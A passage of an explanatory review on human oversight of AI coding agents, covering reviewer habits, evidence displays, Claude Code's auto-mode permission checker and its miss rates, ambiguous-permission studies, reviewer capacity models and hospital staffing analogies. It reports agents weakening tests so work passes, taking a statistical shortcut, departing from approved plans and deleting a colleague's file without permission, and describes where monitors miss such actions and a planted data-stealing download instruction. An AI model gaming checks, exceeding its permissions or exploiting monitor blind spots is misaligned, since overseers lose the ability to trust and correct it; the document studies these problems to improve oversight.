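People also commonly accept a result at work because the process looks reasonable. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often judged finished code by the agent's plan. One said they look at the plan and what the agent did at the end, and don't care what happens in between. This saves a lot of reading, but it assumes the agent followed the plan and carried out each step properly. In the aquarium task, looking up the prices was a good plan, but the agent went wrong by estimating one of them.

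Many developers also treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee good tests. Even if that is true, people would still have to judge the tests. Every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* passed the supplied checks, and programmers in a study by Kaufman and colleagues missed about half of the faulty assertions.

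Another habit was to skim the changes, the agent's explanation or the names of functions for anything odd. Skimming can reveal that the agent forgot a file, but is less likely to reveal that the program ignores a refund, because the surrounding code looks normal.

Developers tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". Reading every line helps only if the reader can recognise a mistake. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer if they agreed, although both could make the same mistake.

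These shortcuts are often sensible. A developer building a quick demonstration may let the agent "run wild", while another who works on a large shared system reads and approves every line. The interviews are a limited guide to current practice because they took place in July and August 2025, 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. Longer runs make it harder to read everything, so shortcuts have probably become more tempting since then. Habit may also encourage shortcuts. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites evidence that as people see more pull requests from agents, they approve more of them and comment less.

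### What to show reviewers and what to ask them to do

Together, these studies suggest giving the reviewer a short list of requirements, the assumptions the agent made, and direct evidence for each important claim. The reviewer should then do at least one check that could prove the work wrong. Researchers have tested the first three measures to some extent, but they have not tested this check.

**Requirements** should come from the original request, so the reviewer can compare the result with what the user wanted. For the gym program, one requirement would be "subtract refunds from the member's total". The third Magentic-UI study tested a list like this together with a list of assumptions. Reviewers took less time with the two lists but did not catch errors at a higher rate. The combination might work better if the marks came from an independent check instead of the agent's account, but the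 study did not try that.

**Assumptions** show the reviewer where the agent filled a gap. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State. Residence affects the price, but only two participants noticed the assumption. A reviewer can correct such an assumption quickly if the display lists it. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies liked these lists, but no study has measured the effect of listing assumptions alone.

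Reviewers should see the original page, file or test output as evidence, since a summary may repeat the agent's mistake. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 14 people, using a system that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the same searches and filters, so that the reviewer can inspect and change them. In one example, the agent had looked for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the reviewer could correct the location on the reopened page.

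With this system, people who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average, compared with 168 seconds with an ordinary display of the answer, source links and log. When the agent was wrong, people using the system found the right answer in 19 of 28 cases (68%), compared with 17 of 28 (61%) with the ordinary display, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The system also missed about one in seven of the pages that people had marked as relevant, so reviewers still need access to the full log.

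**A check that could prove the work wrong** gives a different result if the agent has made a particular mistake. One example is entering a charge and an equal refund. Asking the agent "is this correct?" doesn't qualify, because the agent may answer yes either way. For the failing tests described earlier, the reviewer could put the original fault back into the code and see whether the tests fail again. If they still pass, the agent may have weakened them.

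The best support for this comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, where participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases in which their checks produced evidence that exposed it, and in only 2 of the other 36. But participants chose their own checks, and more skilled programmers may have been better at both choosing checks and fixing the code. No study here compared reviewers told to devise such a check with reviewers left to review as usual, so we don't know how much the instruction would help.

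It may be best to ask for the check before the reviewer sees the agent's conclusion. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's answers made people more accurate when the model was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern. The study used questions with known answers, not agent runs, so the result may not apply to reviewing a log. Having the agent suggest the check would save the reviewer effort, but they would still need to know whether the check tested the right thing.

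## Choosing which decisions reach a person

A reviewer who can spend ten minutes checking a finished program can't spend ten minutes on each of hundreds of commands a day, so whoever sets up the review has to decide which actions a person will never see.

A common approach is to settle the easy cases without human review. A fixed rule lets the agent do harmless things, such as reading a file. Reversible actions run in a restricted space, where a mistake does little damage. A second model judges most of the rest. People decide whether a plan is sound, whether to take an irreversible step, and whether the agent has permission when that is unclear.

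Rules come first because they are fast and give the same answer every time. A model is slower and makes mistakes, and a person's attention runs out.

### Rules and restricted spaces

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system that helps scientists run large computations. By default, its agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They need the user's approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, because an agent could otherwise change the settings that restrict it. They also need approval each time they submit a computation.

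A permission rule can match a command's name or a file's location, but not the file's contents. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of the security instructions developers write for Claude Code, gives the example of "never commit secrets", which means keeping passwords and keys out of the shared code. No permission rule can enforce this instruction, because something has to read the file to check it for secrets.

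A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, whatever command it runs. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the sandbox the company uses for its own coding agents. The agents can reach expected websites, need approval for unfamiliar ones, and cannot reach forbidden ones. OpenAI lets routine actions inside the sandbox through without review. When an agent asks to do something outside it, a separate model decides whether to allow the action. OpenAI uses a separate model because an agent built to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle.

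Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent evidence that it stops attacks. One worrying case is a project whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a program that also steals data. A person would probably approve that command too. Willison trusts a sandbox much more than a check by a model, whose answers can vary. If the sandbox holds no private data, the program has none to steal, whether a person or a model approved it.

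### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode combines rules with a model. Anthropic described the original design in March 2026:

1. **Allowlist.** Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit almost any code, such as one that allows every Python command.
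2. **Edits inside the project.** These run without a check, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
3. **Fast filter.** Everything else goes to a model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. This includes most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.
4. **Slower check.** If the filter objects, the model looks at the action again and reasons through it before deciding.
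5. **Return to the user.** If the slower check also objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

The model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. This stops the agent from persuading the model to approve a command, and it keeps out hostile instructions hidden in files and web pages. But it also removes useful evidence. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the model can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

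In the earlier example of failing tests, the agent could weaken a test by editing a file in the project, and auto mode would let the edit through at step 2. The edit is easy to reverse, but only if somebody notices it. Sorting decisions by reversibility therefore leaves some of the checking to the review at the end of the run.

### What a reviewer of blocked actions would see

In Anthropic's March tests, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real overreaching ones. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, the rates given earlier.

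Suppose that agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At those rates, the results would be roughly:

| | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 9 | 849 | 1 in 92 |
| Filter and slower check | 8 | 40 | 1 in 6 |

The slower check lets through about one more dangerous action but removes some 800 false alarms. About one in six of the remaining blocks would be a dangerous action, so a person who received them all would have a reason to read each one. But they would never see the two dangerous actions the system missed.

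These figures assume, for illustration, that one action in a thousand is dangerous. The 17% is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

When auto mode blocks an action, the user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list while the agent tries something else. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate 20 false alarms, so isolated false alarms should rarely halt a session. Sessions that reach the limit probably involve an agent that keeps trying similar things. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the check lacks information about the user's systems, such as which servers belong to the company. A person who steps in at that point is mostly deciding whether the agent has permission to act.

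Since March, Anthropic has made a newer model the default checker. The model receives a list of what the user has not yet saved to version control before it checks a command that could discard recent work. Anthropic has also added a category of actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, that the check should never approve. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, devised artificial attacks on the check. The check missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

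Some rules have loosened since March, when auto mode blocked agents from sending changes directly to the main version of the shared code. It now normally allows this, so the March error rates describe an older version of the product with somewhat different rules.

### Whether real sessions go better

In the comparison of real sessions mentioned earlier, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it scored 7 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic found a lower rate of harm in auto mode at every level of severity it tested.

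But these are percentages of the sessions that Anthropic's safety software flagged, not of all sessions. If each mode produced 100 seriously harmful sessions, and the software flagged about 1,600 manual sessions and 4,200 auto mode sessions, the shares would be about 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions. Anthropic does not say how many sessions were flagged in each mode, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from differences in flagging.

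Users who kept manual approval may also have been more likely to work on live systems, where an accident does more damage. A fairer comparison would assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions, including those the safety software didn't flag.

### When nobody has said what the agent may touch

Automated checks do much worse when the request leaves the agent's permissions unclear. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checks in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They used 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks from Ji, Li and colleagues' *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an earlier test of auto mode. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say that it may delete only the user's own. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's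 file, and the check approves it.

Across these tasks, the checks approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the agent's permission and blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted ones. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that any of the checks could distinguish permitted actions from unpermitted ones.

A human reviewer with the same information would also have struggled. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, neither the request nor the results of earlier commands contained the rule that the action broke, so someone would have had to ask the user.

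The researchers then added a statement to each request saying which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch. The checks judged the same actions again, with and without it:

| | Unauthorised actions approved, without and with the statement | Permitted actions blocked, without and with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
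| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

Even without the statement, the answers varied between attempts. Claude Code's check wrongly approved 13 of 24 unauthorised actions in the original runs and 16 when it judged them again.

Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more unauthorised actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer every time an action reached the slower check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

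The statement also changed what the agents did. When they repeated all the tasks with this short instruction at the start, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs, so there were none for a person to catch later. Claude Code left the system in the correct state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

Real users will probably benefit less. The researchers wrote complete and correct statements from the benchmark's answer key, but people forget exceptions. The study didn't test partial or mistaken instructions, or measure how often a system would have to interrupt people to ask what they meant.

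Even with clear instructions, Codex's check sometimes approved unauthorised actions because the risk seemed low. In one round, it rated 76 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its reasons included the action being reversible, limited or small. An agent has no right to delete a colleague's file without permission, even if the deletion is easy to undo. A system that sorts actions should therefore check for permission separately from possible damage.

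A limit set as a fixed rule stays in force, but one stated only in conversation can be lost. Claude Code's check will act on an instruction such as "don't push", which tells the agent not to send its changes to the shared code. But in a long session, the software may condense the conversation and drop that message, and the limit with it.

### What people do with plans

The user can settle most of these questions before the run, while reading the agent's plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinize plans more closely.

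Some of the difference probably reflects users' preferences, since the option for turning down a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell Claude what to change. Turning down a plan also wastes little work, because Claude hasn't started carrying it out.

Still, it's hard to ask for a different design without reading at least part of the plan, so the 39% suggests that many people do read plans. It doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in the middle. To find that out, researchers would have to plant known flaws in plans. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers planted single commands instead.

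A plan also needs to be specific. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents proposed an unauthorised action in at most 3% of requests that named the exact target. They did so in between 31% and 75% of the vaguest requests, which gave a range of work items without saying whose they were. A plan to "delete old branches" would be as vague as those requests.

Approving a plan can let an agent do a lot of unreviewed work. In Claude Code, the first option on the usual approval screen accepts the plan and starts auto mode, and the agent may then depart from the approved plan.

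Some agents are designed to ask for fewer plan approvals as they learn about the user, including the experimental coding agent described in *Hedwig* (2026). In a test with a simulated user who approved 95% of requests, it began to skip approval for low-risk plans. Plans that involved security-sensitive files still needed approval, whatever the user's habits. That exception is important because a high approval rate may mean that the user is happy with the agent's work or that they have stopped reading the requests. Without the exception, a user who had stopped reading would have fewer chances to catch a serious mistake.

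### The case against handing approval to software

Two papers argue that good oversight takes more than choosing which prompts a person sees. They share an author, Samir Passi, so they are not fully independent. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, argues that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how the agent may fail, can observe what it does and can control it. Otherwise, an approval prompt only looks like supervision, and the person who clicked may take the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing.

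Their fieldwork in a biology laboratory includes a failure that sorting by risk would miss. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated each fly's average speed and then combined the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to average speed, so the result passed the automatic test. The team found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

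Auto mode would have little reason to stop an agent from reading data, running a calculation or saving the result, because these steps don't harm the computer, but mistakes in them could badly damage a scientific paper. Passi and Singh therefore want deliberate pauses where an expert in the subject would want to check the work. In another task, a researcher in the same laboratory checked a graph of the movements of a fly's left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the lines on the graph did not, the researcher would know that something had already gone wrong.

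Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with a slower harm. People who supervise automated systems get less practice at the work itself but still have to step in when something unusual happens. Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983. Auto mode could have the same effect. A user who has paid no attention for two hours may get a prompt after a third block and have to work out what the agent was attempting.

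If companies train agents on users' approvals, hurried approvals could also reward the agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, not as something they have observed. Their evidence for lost skill is broader but mostly indirect. Much of it comes from older forms of automation, from tasks such as writing essays with AI, and from developers' own accounts of losing concentration.

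Approving commands manually often gave people little understanding to lose. Anthropic's testers let most of the planted commands through, and somebody who clicks "allow" without reading is not practising a skill. This is a good argument against asking people to approve every command, but it doesn't resolve the problem in the fruit fly example, where no command was dangerous.

The two sides also agree more than their titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting limits on agents in advance, letting software check whatever needs no judgement, and requiring explicit approval for consequential steps. They also want agents to group related changes so a person can review them together. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully approves every action.

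Anthropic and Mitchell et al. differ more over how people should use the time that software saves. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Some of this may be because the keenest users adopt it, but somebody still has to review the extra work. Mitchell et al. propose that people spend part of their time working without AI, and record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Neither group has tested whether reviewers who do this catch more of the mistakes that still reach them.

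## Setting how much each reviewer is given

Once software has settled the easy cases, someone has to decide how many of the rest each reviewer gets. Hospitals make a similar decision when they set the number of patients per doctor or nurse. The evidence on what happens when that number rises is plentiful but hard to interpret, because a heavy workload usually comes with tired staff and frequent handovers.

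### A trial that cut hours and raised workload

One of the most useful trials, *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), was designed to study sleep. It compared two rosters for residents (doctors still in specialist training) at six American children's intensive care units. The old roster regularly included shifts of 24 hours or more, while the new one limited shifts to 16 hours. Each unit used both rosters for eight months, in random order. Observers followed the residents around the clock, nurses checked the patients' charts, and two doctors who didn't know which roster was in use classified each suspected error.

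Residents on the new roster made 97.1 serious errors for every 1,000 days of patient care, compared with 79.0 on the old one, although the researchers had expected better-rested doctors to make fewer mistakes. After adjusting for differences between units and periods, the researchers estimated the increase at 53%. The residents slept more on the new roster, about 53 hours a week instead of 49, and did better on tests of alertness.

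The new roster also left fewer residents on duty at a time, so the average number of patients per resident rose from 6.7 to 8.8. After adjusting for this, the researchers found 46% fewer errors under the new roster than under the old one, instead of an increase.

The result of that adjustment depended on treating the number of patients per resident as a continuous scale. When the researchers sorted workloads into four groups instead, the new roster had 26% fewer errors, and with three groups it had 32% more. They call the finding exploratory. The differences between units are perhaps more persuasive, since errors rose at the three units that had the most patients per resident to begin with and fell at the unit that had the fewest.

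The trial doesn't isolate the effect of workload, because sleep and handovers changed too. Tiredness fell, so it is unlikely to have caused the extra errors. Handovers rose by about 25%, according to *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, Brigham and Women’s Hospital's announcement of the results. The rise was similar across the units, so it doesn't easily explain why some did worse and one did much better, but it may have contributed to the average increase in errors.

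The workload explanation fits less well with errors by other staff, which rose even faster than the residents' own. Serious errors by everyone in the units, including nurses and senior doctors, rose from 131.5 to 181.3 per 1,000 patient-days. Subtracting the residents' errors leaves about 53 on the old roster and 84 on the new one. Overstretched residents may have passed work to colleagues. The people collecting the data also knew which roster was in use, so they may have looked harder for errors on one than the other.

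In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, the hospital added a fourth resident to a team of three to keep the workload constant when shifts got shorter. Residents made 36% more serious errors on the long shifts than on the short ones, even though the short shifts led to more handovers.

The two trials suggest that shortening agent reviewers' sessions without hiring more reviewers is risky. Suppose four reviewers each work eight hours a day, and a manager cuts this to six to keep them alert. If the same work has to be done over the same hours, an average of three people will be on duty instead of four, and each will get a third more items an hour, which is about the same increase as the residents had.

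### When patients come and go quickly

Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality*, measured the effect of patient turnover separately from that of staffing levels, using records of nearly 198,000 admissions to one American hospital. They counted a shift as high-turnover if admissions, discharges and transfers were at least one standard deviation above the unit's daytime average. About 7% of shifts met this definition.

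A patient's risk of death rose by 4% for each high-turnover shift during their stay, and by 2% for each shift at least eight nursing hours short of its target. Both measures were in the same statistical model, which also adjusted for the number of patients on the unit, so the turnover result is not just a sign of too few nurses or too many patients.

Turnover is harder to separate from handovers, since every transfer is also a handover between two teams. The researchers had no measure of how tired the nurses were. Because busy shifts were not assigned at random, other things that happen on busy days could explain part of the result.

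The link between turnover and death also depended on which days the researchers counted. When they counted only the previous two days, it disappeared, while the link with understaffing grew to 5% per shift. When they counted only the first five days of each stay, the figure for turnover rose to 7%. Turnover may do most harm early on, when staff are still getting to know the patient, and its effects may take time to appear, but the study can't confirm this.

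Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues (2018), in *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, found a similar result in 138,000 admissions to a second hospital, in the south of England. The risk of death rose by 5% for each day on which admissions per nurse were more than a quarter above the ward's average. This measure rises with either more admissions or fewer nurses, so it separates turnover from staffing less well than the American measure does.

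Griffiths and colleagues also found that each extra hour of care from a registered nurse was associated with a 3% lower risk of death, but extra hours from nursing assistants, who needed no formal training, showed no such association. The evidence on assistants is mixed, because patients also did worse on days with fewer assistants than usual. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful about easing expert reviewers' workload by adding less qualified reviewers. *Looks Fine to Me* also found that beginners fixed far fewer hidden defects than skilled programmers did.

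*Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay* (Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2026), a study of 77,000 admissions in Japan, also found the link between short staffing and deaths, for day shifts but not for evenings and nights. An average over 24 hours can therefore hide the hours when a shortage matters.

### Alerts that doctors override

Responding to computer alerts is the medical task most like answering approval prompts. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn that it interacts with another, and the doctor accepts or overrides the warning. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million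 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. That rate can hardly fall further, so we can learn little from the drug alerts about the effect of volume. The reminders are more informative, because a typical clinician accepted about 19% of them. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

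But the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference. Clinicians also didn't become less responsive to six newly introduced reminders over time, as they would have if they were simply getting used to them. However, *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, an 18-month study of drug alerts at one hospital, found that overrides increased over time, and increased most among doctors who received the most alerts.

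Ancker and colleagues' study separates load from handovers fairly well, since it examines how individual clinicians answered alerts during their own visits. It doesn't measure fatigue, because a yearly count of visits doesn't record whether someone was at the end of a long day. Clinicians with more reminders per visit may also have received more pointless ones, which it was sensible to ignore.

Like an approval rate, an override rate doesn't show how many dangers people miss. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports that experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides to be appropriate, depending on the study. The finding on repeated alerts probably does carry over to agents. If a user has already allowed one exact command in a project, asking again every few minutes gives them little new information and may make them less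 likely to read the next request.

### A model of a reviewer with limited capacity

None of these studies says how many actions a person can review before their attention declines. *Oversight Has a Capacity* makes the question precise with a formula for the reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance that they stop a dangerous action when they see one:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

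Here ℓ is the number of reviews the person has done and C is their capacity. Until they reach C, they catch every dangerous action. After that, each review lowers their reliability by a fixed amount (the slope) until it reaches a minimum, r_min.

The paper treats this decline as a plausible assumption and presents its results as consequences of it. Nobody has fitted the formula to real reviewers, but it is still useful for working out when more review could make a system less safe.

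Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which five are dangerous and spread evenly among the rest. Let C be 25, the slope 0.02 and r_min 0.2. If the reviewer sees all 100 actions, their reliability is 1 for the first 25. It then falls steadily to 0.2 by the 65th and stays there for the last 35. The average is 0.556, so they catch 5 × 0.556, or about 2.8, of the five.

Now suppose that a filter picks out 40 actions for review, including four of the five dangerous ones, and the other 60 run unreviewed. The reviewer's reliability averages 0.94 because they stop before it has fallen far. The fifth dangerous action is certain to get through, but the reviewer catches about 3.8 of the other four (4 × 0.94) instead of 2.2.

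The result depends on how good the filter is and how the work is organised:

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions a person sees | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer sees all 100 | 5 | 2.8 |
| One reviewer sees 40, well chosen | 4 | 3.8 |
| One reviewer sees 40, less well chosen | 3 | 2.8 |
| One reviewer sees 40, chosen at random | 2 on average | 1.9 |
| One reviewer sees the well-chosen 40 first, then the other 60 | 5 | 4.1 |
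| Two reviewers see 50 each | 5 | 4.4 |

A filter that finds three of the five dangerous actions does no better than showing the reviewer everything, and a filter that finds fewer does worse. Filtering also loses its advantage if reviewers tire more slowly. With a capacity of 56 instead of 25, a reviewer who saw all 100 actions would catch slightly more than four dangerous ones, while a reviewer who saw only the well-chosen 40 could catch at most four.

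The fifth arrangement shows that, in this model, reviewing harmless actions does harm only when it uses up the reviewer's attention before dangerous ones arrive. An extra review never affects earlier ones. If the work can wait, as finished code usually can, the reviewer can take the riskiest items first and continue for as long as it seems worthwhile. The last 60 reviews in the example catch only 0.3 of a dangerous action on average, so most organisations would probably stop earlier. Approval prompts are harder to reorder, because an agent is often waiting for each answer.

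The paper's simulation used 125 actions that the author had labelled by hand. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to a person and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% of the dangerous ones through. But 83 of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

The same test shows how difficult it is to choose which actions to escalate. To catch every dangerous action, the filter had to escalate nearly every safe one too. There was also no agreement on which actions were safe. When a language model judged them in three roles, it labelled 45 safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one.

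The most doubtful assumption in the formula is that a fresh reviewer is perfect. A reviewer who performed roughly like Anthropic's testers, catching 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that, would catch an average of 0.55 of the five dangerous actions when reviewing everything and 0.68 when reviewing only the well-chosen 40. The shorter queue is still better, but the reviewer misses most of the dangerous actions either way.

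The formula also leaves out breaks, the time each review takes, and the possibility that reviewers pay more attention when one item in ten is dangerous than when one in twenty is. An attacker can also raise the volume on purpose.

### How many reviewers a queue needs

The number of people needed to keep up with a queue is a matter of arithmetic:

reviewers needed = items per hour × minutes per item ÷ 60

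Participants in Yan's experiment with plain-language prompts took eight seconds per approval prompt. At that pace, one person could answer 450 an hour. Checking finished code takes far longer. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed a hidden defect, and at that pace one person would get through five or six items an hour.

In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, a commentary on AI in the workplace, Tate and Yang say that someone can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but an expert then needs hours to correct it. If each correction takes two hours, one person producing reports at that rate would keep four to eight experts busy.

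This calculation can also show that a plan is unrealistic. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts in a week. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 16,700 hours, which is a week's full-time work for more than 400 people. People read about 50 of them, which would take one person about a working day.

The number of reviewers needed also depends on how long they take to get to know new runs. If a reviewer has ten 20-minute runs on the screen at a time, thirty new ones arrive every hour. If it takes three minutes to find out what each one is for, that work needs 30 × 3 ÷ 60, or 1.5 reviewers, before anybody has approved an action. If the same ten runs stayed on the screen all day, getting to know them would take half an hour in total. Needleman and colleagues make the same point about hospitals, where staffing plans rarely allow for the work that admissions, transfers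 and discharges create.

The answer is also a minimum, because it assumes that items arrive evenly and that reviewers never pause. In the simplest model of a queue, where one person handles items that arrive at random, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by b ÷ (1 − b), where b is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With ten-minute reviews, the average wait is 40 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and more than three hours at 95%. Long waits put pressure on reviewers to work faster, especially when an agent can't continue without an answer.

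The figure most open to abuse is the number of minutes per item. A manager with two reviewers and 60 items an hour can always make the workload look feasible by assuming that each item takes two minutes. It is safer to start with how long reviewers actually take to find faults, and then calculate how many items the team can handle.

### One person and several agents

Many developers now supervise several agents at once, although they couldn't read everything even one agent writes. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while an adult reads about five. One person reading without a break would read between a ninth and a sixth of a single agent's output.

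The researchers interviewed 14 colleagues who regularly run agents in parallel. Most ran two to four at a time, most commonly three. They sometimes found that an agent had stopped to ask a question and nobody had answered. One person switched windows and then could not remember what they had told the first agent to do.

Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps people divide up the work and shows on one screen which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs with the tool, and another 20 minutes for six similar jobs with an ordinary coding assistant.

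| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed, out of 6 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Jobs completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me", out of 7 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Felt in control, out of 7 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Felt they had successfully redirected an agent, out of 7 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The developers completed 63% more jobs per minute and were much better at noticing when an agent needed them. But the small differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. A person can know that an agent has stopped without knowing what is wrong with its work.

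The experiment also left out most of the checking. Participants did not have to review the code, and the researchers confirmed only that each completed job matched a real change. In the staffing sum, the tool raised the number of items per hour, but there is no evidence that it reduced the minutes of review each item needs. Nine of the 16 participants saw no difference when asked which setup made the agents' work easier to verify.

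Some participants thought the tool had made them less careful. One said they tended to keep moving forward and inspect an agent's work less closely. Two others said that when they switched between windows by hand, working out what each agent was doing had refreshed their memory, much as routine care does for a nurse. A tool that spares reviewers this tedious work may therefore also leave them knowing less about what the agents are doing, though the evidence is only a few people's impressions after a short session.

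### What happens to code review

If agents produce more than people can check, a backlog should appear where teams review code before adding it to a product. Osmani (2026), a software engineer who maintains open-source projects, collects figures that suggest this in the essay *Agentic Code Review*. The largest set comes from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high AI use. The median time a review took rose by 441.5%, and the number of code changes accepted without review rose by 31.3%.

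Osmani warns that Faros sells products in this market. The figures are also hard to interpret. Osmani doesn't give the starting point for the 31.3% rise, so unreviewed changes could have gone from 10% to about 13% of the total or from 40% to about 53%. Reviewers may have been unable to keep up, as Osmani infers, but some teams may also have decided that small, low-risk changes no longer needed human review. Similarly, a long review time could mean careful reading or a change that sat untouched for three days.

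Another company, GitClear, reports that people who use AI every day produce about four times as much code as people who don't, while their productivity has risen by only about 12% in a year. Osmani concludes that reviewers have to read four times the code for a tenth more value. But the two figures can't be combined to measure the extra burden on reviewers, because the first compares users with non-users and the second compares users with themselves a year earlier. Stronger developers may also be more likely to use AI daily, in which case they would have written more code anyway.

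Osmani's own routine is closer to the fifth arrangement in the capacity example. Osmani's projects receive more proposed changes in a day than one person could read carefully in an evening, so an agent first sorts them by risk. Osmani then spends a few minutes confirming the ones that look safe and much longer on the dangerous ones. Osmani also recommends refusing to review any change unless it comes with a statement of its purpose and proof that somebody ran it, which moves some of the work back to the submitter.

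A team that still can't keep up can use the staffing calculation to limit how many agents it runs. Two reviewers who need ten minutes per item can check 12 items an hour. If the agents finish 20 an hour, the team has to hire more reviewers, leave some of the work unchecked, or run fewer agents. In the trial of residents' shifts, patients kept arriving when the hospitals shortened the hours, but a company can decide how many agents to start.

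## Deciding whether one reviewer should stay with a run

A team with two reviewers can assign each run to one of them from start to finish, or have both take the next item from a shared queue. With a shared queue, agents don't have to wait because one reviewer is at lunch, but the reviewer who answers may know nothing about the run. Keeping the same reviewer is worth the delay only if knowing the run helps them catch more mistakes.

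Medical researchers have studied the same choice for decades, mostly by comparing patients who happened to keep their doctor with patients who didn't. These comparisons often make a change of doctor look dangerous. Studies that guard better against misleading comparisons mostly find small effects or none.

### Patients who keep the same family doctor

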